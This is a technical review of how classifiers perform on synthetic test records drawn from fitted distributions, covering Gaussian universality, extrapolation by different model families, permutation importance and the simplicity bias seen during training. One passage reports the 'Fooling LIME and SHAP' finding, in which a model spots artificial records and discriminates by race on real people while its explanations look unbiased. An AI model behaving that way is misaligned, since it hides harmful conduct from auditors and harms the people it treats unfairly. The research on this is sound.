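Naive Bayes ranks first on these records, but its accuracy on them can be higher or lower than its accuracy on real records. It is higher for the ten redundant features, where naive Bayes and the equal-weights classifier are the same rule. With two features of variance 1, mean differences of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, naive Bayes correctly classifies 84.1% of real records but only 76.0% of synthetic ones.

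Knowing the limit can help when studying learning methods in general. In *A Bayes-True Data Generator for Evaluation of Supervised and Unsupervised Learning Methods*, Frasch, Lodwich and colleagues (2011) place identical round normal classes at equal distances and adjust the distance to obtain a chosen Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible rule. An experimenter can then tell how much of a classifier's error is avoidable, which is seldom possible with real data. But this Bayes error is a property of the artificial problem. To learn how a classifier will do on a clinic's patients, a tester needs the limit for those patients, and independent sampling changes that limit.

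### The source of the labels

So far, each record's label has been the class whose distributions produced it. Sampling records from distributions fitted to all classes together, and labelling them by a rule, can change the result completely.

Suppose a clinic calls a patient overweight if their weight, in standard deviations from the mean, exceeds their height in the same units. Across all patients, weight and height are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only whether weight is above average, and of one that applies the clinic's rule exactly.

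| Test records | Weight only | Clinic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real patients | 57.2% | 100% |
| Sampled from each class separately, labelled by class | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| Sampled from a pooled fit, labelled by the rule | 75.0% | 100% |

The figures for weight alone on real patients and on the pooled fit come from a standard result. If two linear classifiers both have their thresholds at the mean of normally distributed data, they agree on a fraction 1 − θ/π of the records, where θ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between their weighted sums. Weight and "weight minus height" have a correlation of 0.22 in real patients, which gives 57.2% agreement. When weight and height are independent, the correlation is 0.71, which gives 75%.

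With class-conditional sampling, many patients labelled "overweight" receive a height that exceeds their weight. The clinic's rule classifies these patients correctly, but the test counts the results as errors. Labelling by the rule corrects the labels but does not make the records realistic. Most real patients lie close to the line where the two measurements are equal, so a classifier that ignores height often gets them wrong. The pooled fit puts many more patients far from that line, where weight alone predicts the label better.

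A labelling rule is only available if the features determine the label, which for most diagnoses they do not.

### When a normal fit with the full covariance works

The obvious remedy is to estimate the covariances and sample from a multivariate normal distribution for each class. If the real data are normal, the accuracy on the synthetic data is correct apart from estimation error. Real data are seldom normal, but the accuracy formula requires only that the weighted sum w·x be normal within each class.

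By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, weakly dependent contributions is close to normal even if the contributions are not. A linear classifier sums weighted features, so if it has many features and none dominates, its accuracy may be nearly the same on real records as on records sampled from normal distributions with the same class means and covariances. Researchers call this Gaussian universality or Gaussian equivalence ("Gaussian" means normal).

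Building on proofs by Goldt, Montanari and others, Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* when the training and test errors of such models depend only on the means and covariances of the classes. The numbers of features and training records must both be large and in a fixed ratio, while the number of classes stays fixed. The model must be linear in its features, though a fixed nonlinear transformation may produce those features. The crucial condition is that, within each class, the weighted sum of the features is close to normally distributed for every set of weights that training could produce. In the case where they prove this condition, they also limit the size of the largest weight so that a few features can't dominate the sum.

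Their theorem compares a model trained and tested on the original data with one trained and tested on normal data. In the tests discussed here, the model is trained on real records and only tested on normal ones. The condition on the weighted sum also covers this case, because it applies to every allowed set of weights, including those learned from real data.

Dandi and colleagues tested the idea on clothing images generated by a GAN trained on Fashion-MNIST. They passed the images through a random nonlinear transformation and fitted one normal distribution to each of the ten types of garment. Logistic regression and ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) had very similar errors on the transformed images and on data sampled from the fitted distributions. Because the images came from a GAN, this is weaker evidence about photographs.

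### One normal distribution for all records

A pooled normal fit with the full covariance works under narrower conditions. Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, studied data made up of several normal clusters, with labels generated by a separate linear rule plus noise. The pooled fit gives the right error if the clusters have the same covariance and the labelling rule is unrelated to the positions of their centres. In general, even a small correlation between the rule and the centres makes the predicted error wrong, and strongly unequal covariances can too.

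Pesce and colleagues also gave random labels of this kind to real images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing, and to small photographs (CIFAR-10). The predictions for normally distributed data matched the measured test errors after a random nonlinear transformation of the images, but not for the untransformed photographs. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (2022) goes further and uses labels unrelated to the data.

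These results offer little support for pooled fits in ordinary classification, where the label often indicates which cluster a record belongs to. Diabetic patients, for instance, form a cluster with higher glucose, so the label is closely tied to the cluster centres.

### Known failures

Fitting each class separately does not help if the features that distinguish the classes are far from normal. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024) analyses records built from many independent factors, only a few of which differ between the classes. It proves that matching normal data give the same classifier performance as the original records if and only if these informative factors are normal within each class. The shapes of the other factors' distributions make no difference because their contributions average out.

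In two of their examples, a single informative factor has class means of √2 and −√2 and a variance of 1 within each class. If the variation around the mean is always either +1 or −1, a classifier that uses this factor alone is right every time. If the variation is uniform, it is right 90.8% of the time. On data sampled from a normal fit, its accuracy is Φ(√2) = 92.1% in both cases, which is too low for the ±1 variation and too high for the uniform variation. Normal distributions extend over all values, so they always overlap, and no classifier can reach 100% on them.

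A distribution with the wrong shape can also hide a difference between models. When one informative factor took only two values around each mean, Mai and Liao found that logistic regression was more accurate than the best-tuned classifier trained with squared error. When they trained and tested both classifiers on normally distributed data with the same means and covariances, logistic regression had no advantage.

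Refinetti and colleagues observed a related failure during training. Their two classes filled two rectangles that a straight line could separate. A single artificial neuron first learned the difference between the class means, then moved towards Fisher's linear discriminant, and finally used finer details of the data to reach zero error. Predictions based on normally distributed data were accurate only in the early stages. This suggests that normally distributed test records are least suitable for classifiers that have learned the most from the shape of the real data.

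Predictions from a normal model with matching means and covariances can be wrong for nonlinear features, even if the original measurements are normal. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, studied features computed from normal inputs with random weights, where the numbers of features and training records both grow with the square of the number of inputs. When the target depended on just one direction among the inputs, the normal model's predictions were right only if both training and testing used squared error, so the failure applies to classification accuracy. When the target was a random polynomial of all the inputs, the predictions were right. The normal model was the same for both targets, so it was impossible to tell from means and covariances alone which case would fail. Wen and colleagues' solution is to keep the non-normal component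 along the important direction and use a normal distribution for the rest.

Squared error is a special case because, for a fixed linear model, its average depends only on means and covariances. For records of class y with mean μ_y and covariance Σ_y,

average of (w·x − y)² = wᵀΣ_y w + (w·μ_y − y)².

A test set drawn from a normal distribution with the right means and covariances therefore gives the right mean squared error whatever the shape of the real data, even if it gives the wrong accuracy. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) shows a contrast between squared and absolute error in a regression problem with 30 two-peaked features and 50 training records. The error predicted from normal data was correct when training used squared error, but incorrect when the training objective included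 absolute error.

Yaakoubi and colleagues also derived a general criterion, relying partly on an unproven conjecture. Under this criterion, the weighted sum is normal only if it is also normal when computed with the average of the weights that would be learned from many different training samples. In their experiment on handwritten digits, predictions that assumed a normal weighted sum did not match the measured performance.

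Fitting each subgroup of a class separately can improve the prediction of a classifier's error. Refinetti and colleagues cite a comparison by Loureiro and others in which a classifier had to sort ten kinds of image into two groups. Fitting one normal distribution to each kind predicted the classifier's error more precisely than fitting one to each group. In a clinic, this would mean fitting the records of type 1 and type 2 diabetes patients separately, even if the classifier only has to detect diabetes.

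Most of these results are for the limit where the number of features grows without bound. Mai and Liao found close agreement with only a few hundred features and records. But many tables have ten or twenty columns, some of them categorical, and a classifier may rely mainly on two or three. In that case, the central limit theorem gives little reason to expect the weighted sum of features to be normally distributed.

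## What do different kinds of classifier do with records unlike their training data?

A trained classifier gives an answer for any combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. Training adjusts its outputs only where there are training records. Elsewhere, the output depends on the mathematical form of the model, so two classifiers that agree on nearly every real patient can disagree on a four-year-old who is 180 cm tall. They can also differ in confidence, the probability a classifier assigns to the class it picks.

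### Logistic regression

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features, s = w·x + b, and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The weights are the same everywhere, so the probability keeps moving towards 0 or 1 as a record moves along the direction of the weights, even where there are no training data.

Take again the disease that raises weight by one standard deviation and leaves height unchanged, where weight and height have a correlation of 0.9 within each class. With unlimited training data and equally common classes, logistic regression would arrive at

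s = 5.26 × weight − 4.74 × height − 2.63,

with both measurements in standard deviations from the healthy mean. A patient 1.5 above that mean in both has a 14% probability of disease. For a patient 1.5 above in weight and 1.5 below in height, the probability is 99.9996%. If the data really are normal, this is the correct figure, but the training set will contain practically no such patients to confirm it.

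Independent sampling produces many of these extreme sums. The classifier gives one class a probability above 99% for about 20% of real patients, and 0.4% of those predictions are wrong. When the tester draws weight and height separately, the classifier does this for 54% of the synthetic patients, and 28% of those predictions are wrong.

Linear models extrapolate to more extreme values when they include interactions, which are products of two features. A product can become very large when both features take values that never occur together. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted such a model to 506 records of house values in Boston. It explained 92% of the variance in held-out data, compared with 85% for a neural network and 80% for a random forest. They also tested it on artificial records that combined values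 from one real record with values from others. The real record had a house value of $8,800, but the model predicted about minus one million dollars for one of the artificial records.

### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree divides the feature space into boxes by splitting the data at thresholds, such as "age below 12". Every record in a box gets the same answer, which depends only on the training records in that box. The outermost boxes have no outer edge, and others stretch from a region with training records across one without any.

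Suppose a decision tree predicts whether a patient receives an adult dose. For a 180 cm four-year-old, a tree that splits on age predicts a child's dose, while a tree that splits on height predicts an adult dose. Both trees may be almost equally accurate on real patients. A random forest averages many trees, so its confidence about this patient depends on how many of them split on each feature.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, an expanded version of the paper by Hooker and Mentch, demonstrated this using two features with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was the first feature plus a little noise, and the second feature had no effect. They trained random forests on 200 points and repeated the experiment 100 times. Where there were data, the predictions depended only on the first feature. In the two empty corners of the feature space, where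 one feature was high and the other low, the predictions depended on both. Each tree's prediction there was an average of outcomes from one of the two populated corners, where both features were high or both were low, and trees differed in which corner they used.

Boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees. Its predictions also stay constant beyond the edge of the data, but the sum can include a combination of outputs that no training record produced. If each tree splits on only one feature, a synthetic patient with the riskiest value of every feature gets a more extreme score than any real patient.

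### Neural networks

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the feature space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear function of the features plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows how this structure leads to the high confidence described in its title.

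1. Multiply a record x by a growing factor α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it.
2. In that region, the score of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k holds the weights for that class. The gap between two classes' scores therefore grows in proportion to α, unless v_k·x is the same for both.
3. The network converts scores f₁, f₂, … into probabilities by the softmax function, e^(f_k)/Σ_r e^(f_r), which depends only on the gaps. As they grow, the probability of the leading class tends to 1.

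This holds for almost every starting point, provided no two classes have identical weights in the same region. Hein and colleagues argue that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate that condition.

The theorem describes what happens as the distance from the training data grows without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have limits. It does not directly apply to records sampled from empirical marginals either, since each value stays within its usual range. These records can be off the manifold without being far from the training data, and the theorem does not predict a network's confidence at such short distances.

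At moderate distances from the training data, networks also disagree with one another. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 small networks on the two-feature problem and found that their predictions varied much more away from the data. Any one network's prediction in a corner with no training data therefore depends partly on chance in training.

Developers can also train a network to be less confident on artificial data. Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to give every class the same probability on noise images, half of which they made by shuffling the pixels of training images and blurring the result. These classifiers were much less confident on noise than normally trained ones, but had similar error on real test images.

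### Nearest neighbours and kernels

A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training records closest to a new record and takes a vote. The vote doesn't depend on how far away those neighbours are. If all five nearest patients have diabetes, the classifier's confidence is 100%, even if the closest of them is nothing like the new patient.

Kernel methods give each training record an influence that declines with distance. In the radial basis function (RBF) networks that Hein and colleagues analysed, the score of class k is

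f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where x_l is a training record, α_kl is its weight for class k, and γ controls how fast its influence declines. Far from all the training records, every score approaches zero, so the classes become equally probable. Hein and colleagues prove that each of K classes has a probability within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training record is at least

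(1/γ) ln[ α / ln(1 + Kε) ],

where α is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With two classes, γ = 1 and α = 10, both probabilities lie between 45% and 55% at any distance above about 2.2.

Accuracy counts low-confidence errors in full because it uses only the class with the higher probability, even if the probabilities are 50.01% and 49.99%. Many kernel classifiers, including standard support vector machines, add a constant to the score. Far from the training data, that constant alone determines the class, so all distant records get the same label.

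### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, pretrained on a huge number of synthetic tables. An analyst gives it labelled training records and the records to classify, and it outputs class probabilities without further training. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) explains that once it has the training records, TabPFN is a function from a record to a prediction, like any other fitted model. But its extrapolation follows no simple rule, because it depends on the synthetic tables used in pretraining.

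*From Tables to Time* (2025) gives a reason to expect TabPFN to extrapolate cautiously. Each pretraining task randomly splits a synthetic table into examples and queries, so the correct answers to the queries usually lie within the range of the examples. When the second version of TabPFN forecast time series, its predictions stayed within or close to the range of past values, even when the series had a trend.

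A later version, TabPFN v2.5, did better in *TabularMath* (2026), which used numerical problems with answers outside the training range. Its median R² was 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the mean, compared with 0.999 on a random split of the data. It got only 7.8% of the out-of-range answers exactly right, but the tree ensembles got at most 0.2%. Both studies concern unusually large or small answers, not the classification of records that combine ordinary values in impossible ways.

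*TabPFN* (2025) reports that the model sometimes outperforms specialized methods under covariate shift, where the distribution of the features changes but their relation to the outcome stays the same. Class-conditional independent sampling generally changes that relation too, so success under covariate shift does not imply success on records sampled this way.

TabPFN can also handle many irrelevant or correlated features. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, built tables with two informative features and up to 510 random ones, and others with up to 128 features derived from the informative two. TabPFN still reliably ranked positive records above negative ones. But the test data contained the same correlations as the training data, so these results provide little evidence of how TabPFN performs when sampling removes those correlations. *Empirical Evaluation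 of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers of tabular foundation models generally assume training and test records follow the same distribution.

### Permutation importance

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman introduced random forests along with permutation importance, the column-shuffling method that Hooker and Mentch criticize. Permutation importance samples one feature independently, which breaks its links with both the outcome and the other features. Class-conditional sampling breaks only the links between features and would correspond to shuffling each column separately within each class.

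Hooker and colleagues tested the method on data for which they knew the right answer. They generated ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and computed the outcome as

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise.

The features were independent except for x₁ and x₂, which had a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. A linear model, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units were trained on each dataset of 2,000 records, and this was repeated 50 times.

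When the features were uncorrelated, all three models ranked them in the order of their coefficients. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked them above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. Shuffling either correlated column moved many points into the empty corners of the x₁–x₂ square, so the error depended heavily on predictions there. In a further experiment, larger samples removed the bias toward the correlated features when the correlation was low, but only reduced it when the correlation was high.

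The linear model kept the correct ranking at both correlations. Replacing x_j with an independent draw x′_j changes its prediction by β_j(x′_j − x_j), where β_j is the coefficient of x_j. The mean squared change is 2β_j² times the variance of x_j, whatever the correlation. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) proves that this mean equals the feature's permutation importance, measured by squared error, if the model has learned the true relationship. The linear model could also extrapolate correctly because the true relationship was linear.

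A model's family alone does not determine how badly it extrapolates. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, shuffling inflated the importance of x₁ and x₂ only for the forest. Their network explained about 99% of the variance in new data, so it had probably learned the linear relationship well enough to extrapolate it into the corners. On the Boston housing data, by contrast, the forest was the least affected and the linear model with interactions the most.

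Hooker and colleagues compared four alternatives to simple shuffling:

- draw new values of the feature from its distribution given the other features, and keep the original model;
- drop the feature and train a new model;
- shuffle the feature and train a new model on the shuffled data;
- draw the feature given the others and train a new model on the result.

All four ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation, and gave x₁ and x₂ less importance when they were correlated, since each could partly replace the other. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature seemed important under Breiman's method but quite unimportant after shuffling and retraining. However, in a simulation where extra features added no information, a significance test based on shuffling and retraining often marked them as important. Drawing those features from their distribution given the other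 features kept the false positive rate near the intended 5%.

The three methods that train a new model cannot be used to score an existing classifier, because they replace it. Drawing each feature given the others is still possible but requires a model of how the features depend on one another. Borgonovo and colleagues propose transforming each feature to a normal distribution, predicting it from the others, shuffling the prediction errors and transforming the results back. They prove that this preserves the joint distribution if the transformed features are jointly normal.

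### Explanations based on artificial records

LIME and SHAP are popular methods for explaining a single prediction. LIME makes random changes to the record's features and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. SHAP replaces some of the features with values from a reference set and measures how the output changes. Both methods' explanations can therefore depend on the classifier's outputs for records unlike its training data.

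Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) found in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a second classifier could distinguish artificial records from real ones, and that a model can use this difference to base its decisions on race for real people while appearing unbiased in its explanations. A classifier's behaviour on artificial records may therefore reveal nothing about how it treats real ones.

### When off-manifold behaviour is worth studying

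Sometimes the aim is to find out what a function computes, whether or not its inputs are realistic. Hooker and colleagues call this a "model audit", which summarizes the behaviour of a fixed, trained model, and distinguish it from their own aim of learning about the underlying relationship. For a linear model, shuffling a feature measures the effect of changing it while the others stay the same, which is how a coefficient is usually interpreted. It is legitimate to ask about that effect even if the features never vary separately in practice.

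Such an audit could also show a hospital whether a mistyped height would make its classifier almost certain of a disease. It can find sharp thresholds in regions without data, which methods that examine only small changes to real records would miss.

Measuring a model's accuracy requires correct answers as well as the model's outputs, which are all an audit needs. A patient who could not exist has no correct diagnosis, so differences in score on such records may come from how the models extrapolate and not from what they learned about real patients.

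As an extreme case, suppose a dataset records height twice, in centimetres and in inches, and two equally common classes differ in average height by one standard deviation. After standardizing, the two columns are identical, so any two weights that add up to 1 give the same weighted sum for every real patient. The table below gives the accuracy of three classifiers with such weights and a threshold halfway between the class means.

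| Weights on the two columns | Real records | Independently sampled records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| ½ and ½ | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 and −2 | 69.1% | 55.5% |

All three classifiers make identical predictions on every real record, so the choice between them depends on the training method, not the training data. For example, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights favours weights of ½ and ½. That classifier has the highest score of the three on the synthetic records but is no better on real patients.

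## What happens when image and language models are tested on data that keep only simple statistics?

Belrose and colleagues trained neural networks on real photographs and, at intervals throughout training, tested them on synthetic images sampled from fitted distributions. The networks got better at classifying the synthetic images early in training, then got worse as they started to use structure in real photographs that the synthetic images lack.

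### The test images

All the test sets were class-conditional. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, one for each pixel in each of three colours. The fitted distributions differed in how much of the relationship between these features they preserved.

| Test images | Kept from the real images of each class |
|---|---|
| Independent pixels | The distribution of each pixel value |
| Normal | Means and covariances |
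| Constrained, second order | Means, covariances and the valid range of pixel values |
| Constrained, third order | The same, plus coskewness (averages of products of three features) |

The normal fit needs about 4.7 million covariances per class, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per class from which to estimate them. Belrose and colleagues stabilized these estimates by shrinkage, which blends the measured covariance matrix with a simpler one. The constrained distributions have no convenient formula, so the researchers used a computer to adjust a set of artificial images until their statistics matched those of the real images, while keeping the artificial images as varied as possible.

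Constrained second-order samples based on MNIST are clearly recognizable as handwritten digits. Those based on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, are less recognizable, and those based on CIFAR-10 look nothing like the airplanes, cats and trucks they are supposed to represent.

Belrose and colleagues used these three datasets along with Fashion-MNIST and CIFARNet, a new set of 200,000 larger photographs in ten classes similar to CIFAR-10's. They trained ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2 networks in several sizes. ConvNeXt V2 is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters across the whole image. Training lasted 65,536 steps with 128 images per step. They also trained RegNet-Y networks with a different optimizer to check that the results did not depend on the optimizer.

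### Why networks might learn simple statistics first

The experiment tested a hypothesis that Refinetti and colleagues had named the distributional simplicity bias. It holds that all networks trained by gradient descent learn to use class means first, then covariances, and then more complex relations between features. The hypothesis extends what the researchers saw in a single artificial neuron.

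Belrose and colleagues motivate the hypothesis with a Taylor expansion of the network's loss L, the measure of error that training reduces. For a single feature x with mean μ, the average loss is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + ½L″(μ) E[(x − μ)²] + ⅙L‴(μ) E[(x − μ)³] + …

Each term multiplies a derivative of the network's loss by a moment of the data. The factors ½, ⅙, 1/24 and so on shrink quickly, so the later terms should contribute little at the start of training. Training then adapts the derivatives to the moments of the real data, and the later terms can become important. The argument is informal because it assumes that the loss is smooth and that its higher derivatives start out reasonably small.

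With many features, the second-order term is ½Σᵢⱼ HᵢⱼΣᵢⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to features i and j, and Σᵢⱼ is their covariance. Sampling the features independently removes the terms with i ≠ j. As long as these and all higher-order terms are negligible, a network has the same average loss on real images as on independent pixels. Once the network relies on those terms, the two losses can differ.

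### Accuracy on the synthetic images

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the independent-pixel images peaked first and at the lowest level. Accuracy on the normal samples peaked later and higher, followed by accuracy on the constrained second-order samples. The hypothesis predicts this order. Network size made very little difference.

By the end of training, accuracy on the synthetic images had often fallen below 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. A network that gave every image the same label would also score 10% on a balanced test set, so a score clearly below that means the network's answers still depend on the class the statistics came from, but tend to be wrong. For example, the network might classify noise with a ship's average colours as an airplane, and noise with an airplane's colours as a ship.

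On some datasets, certain networks were briefly more accurate on images whose pixels were sampled independently than on real validation images. This is probably because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and sampling features independently can inflate accuracy when the features are redundant.

The decline was small on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, probably because means and covariances are enough to produce realistic digits and clothes. No network ever did better than chance on SVHN's independent-pixel images. House numbers come in so many colours, fonts and backgrounds that a pixel's average value is little help in identifying the digit. Results on CIFARNet were similar to those on CIFAR-10, with somewhat lower peaks on the normal samples.

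### Real images with another class's statistics

High accuracy on noise might be specific to noise, so Belrose and colleagues also altered real photographs. One method replaces each pixel value with the value that has the same rank in another class. When a photograph of a dog is given the pixel distributions of the goldfish class, the dog is still recognizable, but its fur turns reddish. Another method changes the means and covariances together.

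They then counted how often a network assigned an altered image to the class that had supplied the statistics, which a network that recognized the original object would almost never do. On CIFAR-10, between about 16 and 4,096 training steps, all the networks did this more often than chance for images with altered pixel distributions, and most often at around 512 steps. For images with altered means and covariances, ConvNeXt's rate peaked at over 40% after about 1,024 steps. Early in training, networks therefore classify by simple statistics even when the image still shows a recognizable object of another class.

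Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, obtained a similar result by splitting images into waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). If the statistics are the same everywhere in the image, as they roughly are in a texture, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, while more complex relations, including edges, depend on the phases. Combining the amplitudes of a snake photograph with the phases of a bird photograph produces an image that looks like a noisy bird.

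Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cotton from lace in 16-by-16-pixel patches, and tested it on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two classes. Early in training, the network did about as well on the swapped patches as on the originals, so it must have been using the amplitudes. As it learned to use the phases, its performance on the swapped patches worsened relative to the originals.

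### Language models on random text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text counterpart to independent sampling is unigram text, in which each token is drawn independently according to its overall frequency. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. In general, n-gram statistics are the frequencies of sequences of n tokens.

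Belrose and colleagues prove that these frequencies are moments. Suppose the only tokens are "apple", encoded as (1, 0), and "pear", encoded as (0, 1). "Apple apple pear" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1). The product of the second and fifth numbers is 1 only if the first token is "pear" and the third is "apple", so its average is the probability of that combination. Bigram text therefore corresponds to images that keep their covariances.

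The language models tested were from the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and has many published intermediate checkpoints. The test texts were 2,049 tokens long and used unigram or bigram frequencies from Pythia's training data. Loss was measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. No model's average loss can be lower than the entropy of the source, which is 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram text and 2.04 for the bigram text.

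The loss on both kinds of text fell to a low point between 64 and 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. The first fall and the rise match the image results. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from earlier tokens in the same text. Early in training, the largest model's loss was about the same at every position in a text. After about 8,000 steps, its loss declined from the beginning of a bigram text to the end, as it would if the model's predictions were gradually adapting to the kind of text. This evidence is correlational, because the second fall and the decline within texts appeared at about the same time and the experiment did not isolate one from the other.

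The smallest models got worse again late in training. On text that preserved the frequencies of three- or four-token sequences, the loss never rose, though it levelled off for a while on the three-token text.

A classifier that treats each record separately cannot recover in this way, because it cannot adapt to an unusual test set. The image networks classified each input separately, as do most classifiers for tables.

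### Training on the approximations instead

Refinetti and colleagues had earlier done the reverse experiment, training networks on approximations of CIFAR-10 and testing them on the real photographs. Their simplest approximations were samples from normal distributions fitted to each class, with out-of-range pixel values set to 0 or 255. They also used images from GANs and from a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step.

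They trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, separately on each approximation and on the real photographs, starting from the same weights each time. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on samples from the normal distribution was as accurate on real photographs as the one trained on real photographs. The match lasted longer for better approximations, about 1,000 steps for the GAN images and about 2,000 for the diffusion images. A ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, learned in the same order but faster.

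These results show which statistics are sufficient for learning at each stage, but not how a network trained on real data will behave when only those statistics remain. Accuracy on real images might level off as a network trains on samples from a normal distribution, while a network trained on real images might lose most of its accuracy on such samples.

Refinetti and colleagues ran one test in that direction, in which a ResNet18 with 94% accuracy on real photographs scored 80% on the GAN images. They compare this with 89% for the diffusion images, but according to their notation, the 89% is for a network trained on synthetic images and tested on real ones. The two figures therefore don't show which set of images is the better test.

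### Later replications and disputes

The original experiments used small images and networks designed in 2023 or earlier, but later work has extended the findings to other kinds of model. The closest replication is in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026), which trained a diffusion model on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and tested it on samples from a normal distribution fitted to them. For about the first 1,000 steps, the model's loss was the same on these samples as on real images. After that, its loss was lower on the real images. A second experiment, on photographs of faces, showed the same pattern.

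Bardone and colleagues report that the diffusion model's performance on the simpler samples stagnated, whereas the classifiers' accuracy fell sharply. The difference in tasks may explain this. A diffusion model has to identify the noise added to an image, which has a correct answer even if the image is meaningless, but a classifier is counted correct only if it gives a patch of coloured noise a label such as "cat".

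*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared language models' predictions on real text with the frequencies of sequences of one to five words. It found the same behavioral phases in Pythia and in models with other designs and training data. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that released Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models still encode overall token frequencies along a single internal direction, which in Pythia forms within a few thousand training steps. A trained model that predicts unigram text poorly has therefore not necessarily lost this information. It may still encode the frequencies but make predictions suited to coherent text.

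The reason for these results is less settled than the results themselves. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how networks change during training, suggests that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first. They would then learn low-order statistics first only because nature, or the way people collect data, makes such patterns common. This explanation and a bias toward simple patterns both predict the rise and fall in accuracy on these datasets, but their predictions would differ on data in which a complicated pattern was more common than any simple one.

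*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that restates the findings on simple statistics, notes that controlled changes to training data would give the strongest evidence about the data's effects. It adds that researchers seldom make such changes at realistic scale because of the cost. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, made them at a small scale by editing image datasets so that simple statistics no longer distinguished the classes. Giving all classes the same mean slowed learning in every network they tried. Giving them the same covariances as well had mixed effects. ConvNeXt and Swin networks learned slowly for about 16 passes through the data, then improved abruptly and ended with a lower loss than on the unedited images.

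Quirke and Belrose trace this to a side effect of the editing. Each class needed a different transformation, which distorted the range of possible pixel values differently for each class, and the networks learned to recognize the distortion. Networks can thus learn without simple statistics, although these statistics help. Generating records separately for each class carries a similar risk, because the generator can leave traces that reveal the label.

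### Scoring pretrained networks on normal data

In *What Would Gauss Say About Representations?*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) use samples from normal distributions as a benchmark, even though performance on such samples can fall as a network learns. Their method, SynBench, evaluates pretrained image networks. These networks convert an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, that other classifiers can use.

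1. Generate two classes of noise images. In the basic version, every pixel value is an independent normal draw with variance 1 and mean +s/√d in one class and −s/√d in the other, where d is the number of values in the image. The best possible accuracy is Φ(s).
2. Pass the images through the network and fit a normal distribution to the representations of each class.
3. Find the best linear classifier for those distributions, and measure its accuracy and its margin, meaning how far the correctly classified images lie from the boundary between the classes.
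4. Repeat for values of s from 0.1 to 5, which makes the best possible accuracy range from about 54% to almost 100%.
5. Combine the results for the cases above a chosen accuracy, such as 70%, and divide by the corresponding result for the original noise images. A score near 1 means that the representation has preserved the separation between the classes.

SynBench avoids doubtful labels, because each image's class is the distribution it was sampled from. It also fits a new classifier to the noise, so the network does not have to apply categories it learned from photographs. But the task is narrow. With images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, d is 150,528, and even at s = 5 the class means differ by only 0.026 standard deviations per pixel value. The best way to classify an image is to add up all its values, so the score measures how well the representation preserves tiny differences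 in the overall brightness of noise.

Ko and colleagues nevertheless found a correlation of 0.92 across five networks between the score and average accuracy on 27 real tasks (90% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.99). With four more networks, the correlation was 0.88 (0.61 to 0.97). The correlation with accuracy on a single task was sometimes negative, for example −0.30 for CIFAR-10 and −0.64 for a dataset of flowers. Ko and colleagues reply that no single score could match every task, because the networks rank differently on different real tasks.

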